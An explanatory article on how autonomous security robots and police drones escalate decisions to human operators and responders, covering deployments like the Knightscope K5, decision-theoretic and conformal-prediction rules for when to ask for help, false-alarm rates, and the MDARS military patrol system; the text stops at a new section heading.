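# How autonomous security robots call for human help, and what happens when none is available

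## Security robots, their operators and the people who respond

A security robot is a ground robot or drone that patrols, watches or guards a place for police, a private security firm or armed forces. It covers much of its route without anyone steering, and its software detects people, vehicles and number plates in the camera images. Most security robots have no arms and none has a police officer's powers, so a person has to judge what the images show and decide what to do, and often someone has to travel to the scene.

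Scholars disagree about what counts as a robot. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) loosely defines one as a mechanical object that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and then acts on the world. A camera on a pole, connected to software, does the first two. If the camera is mounted on a motorised base that drives towards an open door, it meets the full definition, though its effect on the world may be very small.

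### What the machines can and cannot do

The K5, a patrol robot made by the Californian company Knightscope, appears often in American news reports. Yang, writing in the *Guardian*, reported that it is 5 feet 4 inches tall, weighs 420 pounds and moves at 3 miles an hour. Landymore's *Ohio Police Fire Robocop for Helping Make Zero Arrests* describes it as limbless and rolling on two wheels. Knightscope's sales page, *The Autonomous Security Force*, lists 360-degree video, thermal imaging, number-plate recognition, strobe lights and two-way audio, and recommends the robot for structured outdoor places such as car parks and campuses. According to eWeek's *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun*, the K5 maps the area in a half-hour training run before its first patrol and rolls onto a charging pad by itself between patrols.

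A K5 can watch a car park all night and talk, but it cannot climb stairs, open a gate or catch anyone who jogs away. Its weight is mostly a hazard. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* recounts two accidents. In 2016 a K5 rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley, and a year later another ended up in a fountain in Washington.

Four-legged robots, or robot dogs, can climb stairs. The New York Police Department leased one from Boston Dynamics and returned it in 2021 after a public outcry; the city later bought two, according to Robotics 24/7's *NYPD to Use Knightscope Security Robot to Help Police City*. In Atlanta, the security firm Undaunted uses one to patrol apartment complexes and building sites. IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* describes a video in which the robot warns suspected burglars, who then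 flee.

That warning worked because the people chose to leave. In Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot, a robot of another make, ordered an onlooker to "leave the premises", and the onlooker outwitted it in a video that reached *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Adam Pioth, who posted the video and often visited the robots, spoke to Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom that partners with 404 Media. He said the robots later stopped shouting at him about trespassing and would instead stop, look at him and drive on very slowly.

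To respond faster, US police forces increasingly keep drones in rooftop docks and launch them when an emergency call comes in, a practice they call "drone as first responder". The *Public Safety Technology* page of the City of Dublin, Ohio, gives typical figures for four such drones there: a response time of 90 seconds or less, a top speed of 45 miles an hour, a three-mile radius, and 20 to 25 minutes over the target before a low battery forces a return. Some models elsewhere carry a loudspeaker, a defibrillator or the overdose drug Narcan, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from CJTTEC, a US centre that evaluates police technology. But a drone still "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient", as the defence lawyer Brandon Henderson says in Fernández's *Called 911?*.

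A drone of this sort is also in an easier position than a patrol robot, because somebody has usually called for help before it takes off and officers may already be on their way. A patrol robot comes across things that nobody has reported, so nobody will come unless it raises the alarm.

Armed forces also use heavier machines, both uncrewed patrol vehicles and fixed sentry posts, to guard base perimeters and stretches of border. Some carry weapons and can injure someone at a distance, which a K5 cannot do, but a weapon doesn't help a machine check a stranger's papers or walk him to the gate. A military sentry robot therefore needs a soldier within reach for much the same reasons that a K5 needs a guard.

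### From the robot to the responder

A robot calls for help over the command link, the communication channel that carries status and video from the robot and orders back to it. The call reaches a control room, where an operator watches the robots, answers their requests and can command them. If the operator decides to send someone, the request goes to a responder, the guard, officer or soldier who goes to the scene. An escalation is any transfer of a decision or task from the robot to a person, or from one person to another with more authority or better means.

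Knightscope divides this chain into seven levels. Software runs the lowest three, which cover detecting events, sorting them, and moving robots or playing voice warnings. At the next four, a remote analyst checks whatever the software passes up, a supervisor makes the decisions, a guard goes to the scene, and the police get involved when the legal threshold is met. The company says that 90% of ordinary security alerts are noise and that its software clears these before anyone sees them, but it gives no data for the figure. If the figure is right, the operator's knowledge of a site depends heavily on which alerts the software discards.

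Police drone programmes assign the same roles to different people. According to CJTTEC, a communications operator in Brookhaven, Georgia, listens to emergency calls live and uses a mental checklist to decide whether a drone would help. If so, the operator asks a pilot on one of two rooftops to launch it, and the video goes to supervisors and the officers on their way. The programme handled over 1,700 calls in 2024, and the drone arrived first in 72% of them.

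Suppose a wheeled patrol robot is working at a storage depot at 2 a.m. (Storage facilities are among the sites where K5s work, according to Uncrewed Systems' *Knightscope K5 robot*.) Its thermal camera detects a person standing by the fence. The robot cannot tell whether this is a night-shift employee on a cigarette break or someone who has just climbed over. It can light up the fence, record, speak through its loudspeaker and keep the person in view as long as they do not run.

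Security robots can have trouble with situations that call for judgment, though better software might help. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media's partner that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside their training data, and guards meet ambiguous situations every day. A K5 robot on trial at San Antonio International Airport in 2024 struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around.

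A human guard would ask the person by the fence who they are and listen to the answer. The robot's best option is to let a human operator do this remotely. It sends video over the command link to the operator, some miles away, who talks to the person through the robot's speaker and, if the answers are unconvincing, sends a guard or calls the police. If the operator misjudges the situation, police may confront a man on his cigarette break in the middle of the night, or a thief may have an hour to steal undisturbed.

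### Three kinds of backup

Backup here means any help the robot can call on, whether from an operator, a responder or another robot. An operator can judge the situation and give the robot permission to act. A responder can intervene physically and, if they are a police officer, make an arrest. Another robot can provide a second viewpoint, or continue the patrol while the first stays with the person at the fence. A Knightscope representative told eWeek that the company would not install fewer than two robots at a site, "so they can keep eyes on each other". It has not kept to that rule, since New York's subway trial had a single K5.

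Any of the three can be missing while the others are available. Suppose the depot's operator sees clearly that the person is cutting the fence, but the only guard on duty covers several sites by car and is at the farthest one. The operator can answer the robot within seconds, but nobody can stop the theft. Or suppose the guard is in the gatehouse, two hundred metres away, but the command link has failed and nobody has told the guard about the intruder. A second robot can be present in both situations, but it only provides more video of the same person.

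Real trials have come close to these cases. San Antonio's airport had staff on site, but according to Landymore, its K5 could not give them a working live video and audio feed, so there was no working way to consult them. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* reports that New York's subway K5 had a button that connected passengers to a live representative. Police officers also had to escort the machine. A robot that always has an officer beside it never lacks a responder, but it doesn't save anyone work.

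### Who controls what

People can control a robot more or less closely, and three terms describe the main arrangements.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance. Many police drones fly this way. A pilot in a remote centre launches the drone and flies it by hand all the way to the scene, which CJTTEC calls a remote manual launch.

With a human in the loop, the robot may not take a given action until a person approves it. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a student project whose system flags a person who is loitering, lying down or trespassing, and automatically sends the patrol robot there. When the robot arrives, the screen switches to live video, and an officer must confirm the emergency before notifying the police.

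With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The police in Miami Beach, Florida, are testing such a feature. When an officer at a traffic stop requests backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and a drone takes off and flies there with no one at the controls. Staff can watch the video and recall the drone. Most flights in Miami Beach are still manual, but automation is attractive because it lets one operator run several drones at once, as EFF, a digital-rights group, points out.

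These terms describe actions better than whole robots. The robot at the depot patrols with a human on the loop, but it needs a human in the loop before anyone calls the police. The operator may switch to teleoperation for half a minute to see the person's face better. Sales language blurs these distinctions. Knightscope advertises an "accountable human in the loop", meaning its supervisor, but in the company's own scheme the automated voice warnings go out one level below the first level that involves a human.

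The distinction matters most when the command link fails. A teleoperated robot then has no driver. A robot that needs approval for an action cannot take it, however urgent it is. With a human on the loop, the robot still acts, but the supervisor can no longer stop it.

### How far such robots are in use in 2026

Ground robots remain rare, and many trials have ended. For an investigation published jointly with 404 Media, Proof News searched news articles and contacted contract holders. It found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended. NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) reported the count in August. Knightscope had won and lost the most contracts. Salem, Oregon, switched off three Daxbots in April 2026 after a three-month pilot in a downtown parking garage, citing a lack of further funding.

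The count is a minimum, because a warehouse or hospital that rents a robot has no reason to announce it. Some customers do renew their contracts. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope announces seven contract renewals, 5th-generation security robot upgrades* (2025), which passes on a company announcement, lists four private clients with six robots between them, including a Texas hospital entering its seventh year. Knightscope's figure of 434 clients doesn't show how many robots are in use, because the company also sells fixed cameras and emergency call towers. In a sign of the robots' limits, Knightscope announced in 2026 that it had bought a firm of human security guards. It now offers robot, operator and responder under one contract.

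Drone use, by contrast, is growing. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued more than 950 waivers for police, fire and rescue drones in eight months, according to its *Drone Debrief*. By February 2026, over 1,000 public safety agencies held the waiver that a drone-as-first-responder programme needs, by EFF's count, though not all of them had started flying. Where they have, the drone often saves a responder the trip. Cincinnati's police called an officer off 21% of the time, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a conference session sponsored by a drone maker. Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in Philadelphia and in Montgomery County, Maryland, which Fernández reports. On second-priority calls, such as a shop theft in progress, drones arrived about two minutes sooner than the typical response. The researchers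 would not say whether that was worth the money and the loss of privacy.

Dublin, Ohio, has tried both kinds of machine. Its K5, "DubBot", began patrolling the Rock Cress parking garage on 25 July 2025, and the city ended the programme on 12 May 2026, as Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*. The robot identified no criminal incidents and contributed to no tickets or arrests. The city had paid $128,080 for a year of two robots, but the second, meant for a riverside park, never went into service. An expected refund of $60,532 would bring the cost of the trial to $67,548, or roughly $230 per day. After the trial began, the city also fitted the garage with gate arms and mirrors. It still lists its four drones among its police equipment.

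DubBot was probably a failure as a purchase, and critics have treated it as a failure outright, but it is weaker evidence about whether a robot can call for help. The robot carried an emergency button for reaching dispatchers. *Ohio Gives Up On Robot Cop After 10 Months* (Prada, 2026) cites city officials as saying that the robot never spotted an event that required a police response, so by their account no detection by the robot ever tested the rest of the alert and response process. The published figures are consistent with either a quiet garage or a robot that missed events.

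## How a robot decides to ask for help

A security robot asks for help under conditions that its maker or customer set in advance. Usually, it has detected something it was set to flag. Cobalt Robotics, an American company, built indoor robots for offices, museums and warehouses. According to Security Magazine's *Flexible and reliable security*, they flag unknown people, open doors, suspicious items, water and unusual sounds, which would include a gunshot. Knightscope lets customers write a watch list of number plates and phone hardware addresses, such as those of a dismissed employee or a domestic abuser. When a robot detects a listed plate or phone, the security team gets an alert with the reason for the listing and, if the customer has loaded one, a photograph.

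Sometimes another device detects a possible problem first. Boston Dynamics' *Intro to robotic perimeter security* describes robots that respond to alarms from electric fences, access panels and intrusion sensors. The company says these alarms can often be false, in which case the robot saves a guard the trip.

Other triggers have nothing to do with intruders, such as a failed wheel motor or a lorry blocking the lane, which a robot without arms can do little about. A covered lens is a fault, but it may also mean a crime is in progress. The robot may have a clear view of the scene but rate two responses almost equally, and most research on asking for help deals with this kind of low confidence. A rule may also reserve the action for a person, however confident the software is. In the Carnegie Mellon University project, for instance, the officer can dismiss an alert when the flagged people turn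 out to be playing frisbee.

Bystanders can also request help, even when the robot's sensors have detected nothing. The software company Salesforce has office robots with a "call" button that opens a live video call with a security operator. Employees can also ask Cobalt's robots aloud for a human, according to Axios' *Robots are your new office security guard* (2023).

A correct detection can still turn out to be trivial. In Cobalt Robotics' *Human and machine work together for a more safe and secure workplace*, a robot finds a door propped open at 10:20 p.m. and alerts the company's remote operator, who calls the building manager. The robot watches the door until building security arrives at 11:05. By 11:11 they have established that nobody has broken in and that a delivery driver forgot to shut the door after dropping off a package.

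### When a question is worth its cost

Nobody would want the robot to ignore an open door at night, but that request took up several people for most of an hour. Decision theory gives a simple rule for weighing the two. The robot should ask when

expected loss of its best action alone > cost of asking + loss that remains after a person has decided.

The expected loss of an action is the sum of its losses in each possible situation, each multiplied by the probability of that situation. The last term is there because people make mistakes too.

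Suppose again that a person is standing by the depot fence at 2 a.m., and the robot's software puts the probability that this is an employee at 90%. Ignoring an intruder carries a penalty of 100, in whatever unit the depot likes, and challenging an employee through the loudspeaker carries a penalty of 5 for the annoyance. Asking the operator carries a penalty of 2, plus an average of 0.5 for the errors the operator still makes. These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule.

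| Action | Expected cost if 90% sure it is an employee | Expected cost if 99.5% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the person | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 |
| Challenge the person | 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.995 × 5 ≈ 5 |
| Ask the operator | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

With these costs, the robot should ask for help when the probability that a person is an intruder is between 2.5% and 50%. Above 50%, it should challenge the person, who is probably an intruder. A robot that is 90% sure a person is not an intruder should therefore ask. If it is 99.5% sure, it should drive on, although it will then ignore one intruder in every 200 such encounters.

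That upper limit depends on the generous assumption that every intruder runs away when a robot speaks. If half of them ignored the loudspeaker, a challenge would carry a penalty of at least 5 at any probability, and the robot would never do better by challenging alone than by asking. The penalty for asking also rises when operators are busy. If it were 5 instead of 2, the robot in the 90% case should challenge the person without asking.

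*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies the same rule to a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The human it can ask gives a correct answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The paper assigns a penalty of 1 to a correct repair, 11 to a wrong repair (including undoing it and starting again) and 3 to a question. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking. The robot should therefore ask when p is below about 0.59. If the penalty for a question is only 1, this threshold rises to 0.82, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

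Here p measures how good this particular robot is, and a weak robot should ask about things that a better one could settle. Pathak and Krishna also let the robot consult another of its own sensors first, at a penalty of 0.5. This helped a lot in their simulation, where a classifier identified why an object had slipped from the gripper with 99% accuracy from force data but only 55% from camera images. For a patrol robot, the equivalent may be driving ten metres to get a better view without needing anyone's attention.

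### Rare intruders and frequent false alarms

Suppose the depot's robot comes across 1,000 harmless people, foxes and plastic bags for every real intruder, and its software wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Even if it catches every intruder, it will send about 20 false requests for each true one, so a request has less than a 5% chance of being real. This is an example of the base-rate problem, in which even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms because the thing being detected is very rare.

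At the depot's costs, asking for help is worthwhile even with 20 false requests for each true one. The 21 requests cost 2.5 each, or 52.5 together, while ignoring the intruder costs 100. The break-even point is 39 false requests for each true one. If the software flagged 5% of harmless detections, there would be 50 false requests per intruder, and the depot would be better off with a robot that never asked for help.

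This calculation assumes that the operator checks the twenty-first request as carefully as the first, which is doubtful. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) points out that a robot can constantly behave oddly without failing, and that the resulting false alarms overload operators and lower their trust in robots. The 0.5 for remaining human error would then grow with every false alarm.

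It is hard to find out what share of events at a guarded site are serious, but serious events seem to be rare. According to Cobalt Robotics' *Cobalt Command Center*, most sites see very little activity requiring intervention. ASIS International's *Human and Tech Collaboration* describes thousands of alerts a day and extremely high false-alarm rates in many facilities, but it gives no measured rate, and its author co-founded a company that sells software for this problem.

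### How many false alarms robots and cameras produce

Engineers distinguish false alarms from nuisance alarms. UFGS, a set of model specifications for US government construction, defines a false alarm as one caused by noise inside the sensor or another component. A nuisance alarm is caused by something outside the equipment that resembles an intruder, such as wildlife. An employee on a cigarette break fits neither definition well, because the sensor has correctly detected a person and the only question is whether that person is allowed to be there. Better sensors won't prevent this kind of request for help, but giving the robot access to the staff rota might.

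The same specification suggests a limit of one false alarm per sensor zone every 30 days. *Radar Based Intruder Detection For A Robotic Security System* gives the limit for MDARS-Exterior, a US military programme for outdoor patrol robots, as one false or nuisance alarm per robot per shift. The robot was also supposed to detect at least 95% of intruders at the more sensitive sites and 90% at the others. These figures are buyers' targets, and measurements of actual performance are much scarcer.

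*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports an audit of software that looks for unusual events in surveillance footage. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the abnormal frames, the median system raised about 31,931 false alarms an hour. The audit counted single frames at ten per second, or 36,000 an hour, so the median system was wrongly flagging nearly nine in ten. A real product would merge consecutive frames into one alert, so an operator would see far fewer alerts, but a system that flags nearly 90% of all frames to catch 90% of the abnormal ones is doing little better than guessing. Performance was somewhat better (26,406 false alarms an hour) when the test footage came from the same collection as the training footage. It was at chance when the footage came from a different collection, which is the closer match to installing a robot at a new site.

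Narrower tasks give much better results. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tests software that detects when someone has covered or tampered with a camera. The best methods raised no false alarms in nine hours of public footage, whereas two simple methods raised more than 40 an hour on clips with bad weather, camera shake and similar disturbances. Nine hours without a false alarm is only enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that the main method raises fewer than eight per camera per day, which doesn't prove that it meets the MDARS limit.

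Tests on actual patrol robots tend to report accuracy over a set of trials. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a robot judged 114 of 125 trials correctly (91.2%), then placed simulated phone calls, sent email alerts and set off a siren. This score gives little idea of how many calls the robot would make on a quiet night, when nearly everything it passes is harmless.

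Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real events, as *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) notes. Requiring an alarm to persist before it reaches the operator has the same drawback, because it can suppress a real event that happens only once. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* suggests letting software learn from the alerts that operators dismiss. This would probably work for alerts about foxes, but it is riskier for alerts about people, because an operator who dismisses them too hastily would train the robot to ignore similar ones.

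A second robot can also check the first. *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol* (2023) studies patrols that look for faint signals, such as those of a hidden listening device, and alert a person once the robots agree. When the sensors are noisy, the robots raise fewer false alarms if they communicate only moderately. Presumably, with more communication, one robot's mistake spreads to the rest before they have looked for themselves.

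### Conformal prediction as a trigger

The cost rule needs a probability, but the probabilities robot software produces are often wrong. Answers that a model scores at 99% may be right only 80% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns these unreliable scores into a rule for when to ask for help, with a guaranteed success rate under certain conditions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it, in a system called KnowNo, to robots whose plans come from a large language model.

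1. People collect example situations of the sort the robot will meet and label each with the correct action. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took them up to four hours to label. This is the calibration set.
2. For each example, the language model proposes four actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives every option a score between 0 and 1. The software notes how far the score of the correct action falls short of 1.
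3. The software sorts these shortfalls and picks a cut-off. With N examples and a target success rate of 1 − ε, the cut-off is the shortfall at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 99 examples and a 90% target, it is the 90th smallest. One minus the cut-off is the threshold.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that scores at least as high as the threshold. If exactly one remains, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

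Suppose the cut-off at the depot is 0.8, so an option must score at least 0.2 to stay in the set. If "continue the patrol" scores 0.55 and "challenge the person" scores 0.30, both stay and the robot asks for help. If "continue the patrol" scores 0.93 and no other option reaches 0.2, the robot continues the patrol without asking.

This works because, if the new situation is of the same kind as the 99 examples, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest, in which case the correct action is in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A worse model leads to a lower threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

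A robot on patrol makes many decisions in a row, and each affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence of decisions as one example and use the lowest score the model gives a correct action at any step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same lowest score for robots on longer missions.

In 2023 tests, the method came close to its targets, but the robots asked for help often. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of 75%. It completed 74% of the trials, against 38% when it always took the highest-scoring action and never asked. But it asked at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, a mobile robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked in 67% of the cases. It finished only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not whether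 the robot can carry it out. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose, the robot would have had to ask in 86% of the kitchen cases. Both GPT-3.5 and the model used in the main tests are long out of date, and better ones should need less help.

### Robots run by vision and language models

Many newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to judge the scene directly. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to such a model's scores for a robot that searches unfamiliar places for an object, a task fairly close to patrolling. The robot arm in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) can ask for two kinds of help. It simulates ten possible courses of action and describes each outcome in words, and a vision-language model picks the ones that fit the instruction. The robot asks a question if several fit, and asks a person to take over the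 controls if only "none of the above" remains.

That distinction would suit a security robot, since answering a question takes an operator seconds, while teleoperation takes the operator's full attention. In a cup-placing task, the arm needed human help for 6% of the steps, counting each question as one step. This compares with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several versions of its control software disagreed. When told to reason step by step before stating its confidence, the model rated nearly every situation as ambiguous, and the robot asked almost every time.

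Pathak and Krishna found that a model's stated confidence can be completely uninformative. They showed six fairly small open vision-language models pictures of failed grasps and failed searches. One model reported a confidence of 50 for every failed grasp, and another reported 100 even when its answer was "cannot be determined". They also tested the effect of answer order in six combinations of model and failure type. In three of these, the model chose "cannot be determined" 78 to 100% of the time when it was last in the list, but at most 6% of the time when it was first. Changing the penalty for asking a question had no effect on the models' behavior, and three of them asked every time, or nearly every time, whatever the penalty. Larger models may well do better, but Pathak and Krishna didn't test any.

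Conformal prediction doesn't help if a model's scores are the same whether its answer is right or wrong, because the robot can then reach the method's target only by asking for help nearly every time. It is better to measure how often the robot is right and base the decision on that rate and the stated costs, as Pathak and Krishna recommend.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a similar method for robots in which one model turns images and instructions directly into movements. They train a separate model to predict how far the robot's next movement will differ from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run whole tasks at many candidate values and count the failures. They discard any value whose low failure count might be luck,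 then choose the remaining value that produces the fewest requests for help.

The robots reached the target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and achieved 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. The targets ranged from 35 to 80%, which would be low for a guard. One model succeeded in 72% of tasks when it chose when to ask for help, compared with 65.5% when it asked equally often but at random. However, it asked at 49% of its decision points. All the tests took place in simulation, and the "expert" who answered was another computer program.

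### Where the guarantee stops

All these guarantees require the robot to work in conditions like those in its calibration data. If a depot calibrates its robot in June and adds a night shift in November, the conditions no longer match, even though the robot is the same. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates everyday-language instructions into formal robot plans, tested this kind of mismatch with unfamiliar types of instructions. The guarantee no longer held, though the system still performed reasonably well. Changing the robot can also invalidate the guarantee. Liu and colleagues' robots store the expert's corrections for later use, and each update requires a new calibration on new test tasks. An intruder can also change the conditions deliberately, for example by learning that the robot ignores people in high-visibility vests and wearing one.

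The promised success rate is an average over all situations, so it can hide failures in rare ones. At the depot, 1,000 out of 1,001 situations are harmless. A robot there could therefore be right 99% of the time and still ignore every intruder. The depot could calibrate separately on intrusions, but for a 95% target it would need at least 19 of them, and most sites would have to stage these with their own staff. It is unclear whether staged intrusions resemble real ones closely enough.

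The guarantee also holds only if a person answers, and answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues assume. Pathak and Krishna's robots asked an imperfect simulated human, and their accuracy when they asked was 70 to 81%, about the same as the human's reliability. When the reply described what had happened ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers") instead of naming the cause in the robot's own terms, the accuracy of two of the four models fell from nearly 80% to around 50%. An operator's reply such as "he looks fine to me" may lower accuracy in the same way.

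If no one answers, the set of plausible actions still contains the right one at the guaranteed rate, but the robot cannot identify it. Ren and colleagues' sorting arm asked for help in 92% of its trials, so without a person it could have finished only 8% of them under its own rules. If it had guessed instead, its success rate would have been 38%.

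## How a request reaches the right person

One of the best-documented designs for getting a robot's request to someone who can act on it is more than thirty years old. It comes from MDARS, the US military programme for outdoor patrol robots, which also built robots to patrol warehouses. Laird, Everett and colleagues report in *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot* that the indoor project began in 1989 as a way to get more out of a shrinking guard force. Its engineers published the control-room design, the rules for dividing a guard's attention and an account of what went wrong in a trial.

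### An alarm in a military warehouse

*Controlling Multiple Security Robots in a Warehouse Environment*, by Everett, Gilbreath and colleagues, describes the prototype as it was in 1994 at a government storage facility in San Diego. It had two real robots and four simulated ones, and the engineers were planning for eight. A robot drives a random route between the shelves and stops at random points to watch for intruders. If it detects one, the alarm takes the following path.

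1. The robot's own software checks the detection and filters out nuisance alarms. No alarm goes any further until this software has confirmed an intruder. Meanwhile the camera turns towards the disturbance, and live video goes to the guard's console on a separate radio channel.
2. A control-room computer, the link server, asks the robot for its status, and the alarm is part of the answer. Engineers call this polling. The robot has to wait for the question, because MDARS robots never start a communication themselves.
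3. The link server stores the answer where the other computers can read it. The supervisor computer, which ranks all the problems on the site, puts the intrusion at or near the top of its list. Its map centres on whichever robot has the most urgent problem.
4. The supervisor computer assigns the robot to the next free operator station, which has a screen and a joystick. The guard sitting there can aim the camera, drive the robot and judge whether there really is an intruder.

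A robot with an intruder in view has to wait for the link server to poll it, but the wait is short. If the server polled eight robots in turn and spent a quarter of a second on each (invented figures), an alarm would wait two seconds at most. Polling also lets the server detect when a robot can't communicate. A robot that only calls when it has a problem sends nothing on a quiet night, and it also sends nothing when its radio is dead. A polled robot should answer every time. If it doesn't, the link server repeats the command a set number of times and then marks the robot as non-responsive.

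The weak point of this arrangement is the link server, since no robot can report anything while it is down.

The prototype could also reach someone when the guard post was empty. If an event needed a person, the link server dialled an outside line and played a spoken message to a designated person, who could then take control of the computers by modem. Everett and colleagues planned to add video, but the phone line did not yet carry pictures from the robot, so this person had to assess an alarm without seeing the scene. They describe no check that a person, rather than an answering machine, had taken the call.

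### Eight robots and one operator station

The 1994 prototype had one operator station for up to eight robots, so the guard could deal with only one robot at a time. What the other seven did meanwhile depended on whether they needed a person. A patent on the same design, by Laird, Gilbreath and Everett, in *System for assigning computer resources to control multiple computer directed devices*, gives an example ranking of events from 0, the most urgent, to 10. These are some of them:

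| Rank | Event | What the supervisor computer assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion alarm | A planning computer and the guard |
| 3 | Robot lost | A planning computer and the guard |
| 5 | Failed self-test | A planning computer and the guard |
| 6 | Low battery | A planning computer |
| 8 | Path blocked | A planning computer, plus the guard if it finds no way round |
| 9 | Robot idle | A planning computer, to send a new patrol route |

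A planning computer works out routes and sends them to the robots. Each robot needs a new route when it finishes one, so the patrols would soon stop if the guard's robot occupied the only planning computer. The patent therefore recommends at least one more planning computer than there are operator stations. With two planning computers, one can help the guard deal with the intruder while the other keeps the remaining robots on patrol. The system can also handle events that need only a planning computer ahead of earlier ones that are waiting for the guard.

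Robots that need the guard wait in a queue. An intrusion alarm can pull the guard away from less urgent work, but the supervisor computer handles two intrusion alarms in the order they occurred, regardless of what the cameras show. An intruder who knew this could set off one robot's alarm and then break in near another.

Ranking events by type is crude in other ways. A failed self-test ranks fifth even if it failed because someone has just attacked the robot. Under the patent's example rules, the system assigns neither a planning computer nor a guard to a robot that goes offline. A failure message appears on the main screen, and the guard has to notice it.

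### The trial at Anniston Army Depot

The system ran at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama from March to October 1998, and the depot's own guards eventually took it over. Two robots shared one warehouse, and an optical fibre link connected them to the guards' console in a guard post in another building. The engineers had first run everything from a rented trailer beside the warehouse, because earlier projects had introduced guards to unfinished robots and never regained their goodwill. Installation took well over 500 hours of work over about nine months.

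The guards received about two hours of training, and their supervisors three. Laird and colleagues, who had built the system, later judged this far too little and thought the supervisors' course should have lasted perhaps two weeks. During the training, the guards told the engineers that they did not know exactly where the warehouse was. Their screens showed only a plan of the building, so a guard could have received an intruder's position to within a few metres and still been unsure which way to drive. The engineers added the neighbouring buildings and an arrow pointing north.

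After several months of reliable operation, the intrusion sensors began to report intruders "with a high degree of certainty" when nobody was there. The sensors sit on a spinning dish, and small brushes carry electrical signals to and from it. Dust from the worn brushes had fallen onto a circuit board and caused short circuits. The software that filters out nuisance alarms did not stop these false reports, presumably because the faulty signals looked like strong detections. An insulating coating solved the problem.

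Cracks in the concrete also led to calls for help. The robots had no shock absorbers on their wheels, so driving over a crack could shake the bumper hard enough to trigger its safety switches. The robot then stopped, the system reported an emergency halt, and a guard had to press "Resume" before the patrol could continue. The same switches would also stop a robot that had run into somebody, so it was useful to have a guard who could check the video before restarting it. Cracks that ran along the route were more trouble because a wheel could drop into one and jam, and sometimes a person had to go to the warehouse and lift or push the robot out.

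Some failures left the warehouse without a patrol. Twice, a guard halted a robot on its charger, and nobody could establish why. The battery still charged, but the halt had stopped the program that clears the low-battery warning, so the robot did not return to its patrol. The schedule could also leave both robots on their chargers at once. Under the patent's rules, a planning computer handles a low battery without a person's help, so a guard might not have noticed either problem for some time.

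The machinery worked fairly well. The control software never crashed, and the robots got lost only three times after the guards took over, twice because of clutter in the aisles and once because of a long power cut in a storm. Some guards used the system more than others, and some refused to use it at all. The report doesn't include the number of alarms or the guards' response times, so we can learn little from the trial about how well people answered the robots.

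### Handing the robot to the commander on the scene

The Anniston console connected a robot to a guard at a desk, but someone also has to go to the scene of a real intrusion. In 2003, Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues extended the design to include responders in *Command and Control for Mixed Manned and Unmanned Security Forces*. When a robot reports a problem, the dispatcher at headquarters can send a nearby patrol team. The team's truck carries a camera and a GPS receiver, so the dispatcher's map shows the responders as well as the robots. The team is supposed to have access to the robot's live sensor data on the way.

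Once the team arrives, the dispatcher can share control of the robot with the commander on the scene or hand it over. The commander steers the robot from a laptop or a handheld controller. One military policeman involved in the tests compared the robot to a police dog, which a team can post at an entrance or send ahead into an unexplored area.

Carroll and colleagues also compare the handover to one air traffic controller passing an aircraft to another. The dispatcher and the commander both continue to monitor the robot, communicate with it and take responsibility for avoiding conflicts. This helps if the commander suddenly has to put down the robot's controller, but it also lets each of them assume that the other is watching. In air traffic control, responsibility passes only after the receiving controller accepts the aircraft, but the 2003 paper mentions no such step for the robot.

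The design also lets the guard mark each intruder on the map as acknowledged, rejected or authorised. The guard could use the last label for the depot employee on a cigarette break. The system could in theory handle 255 robots and sensors, and it is unclear how one guard would keep up with the labelling. The paper names computing power and radio bandwidth as limits but does not discuss the guard's attention.

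### The emergency button in Huntington Park

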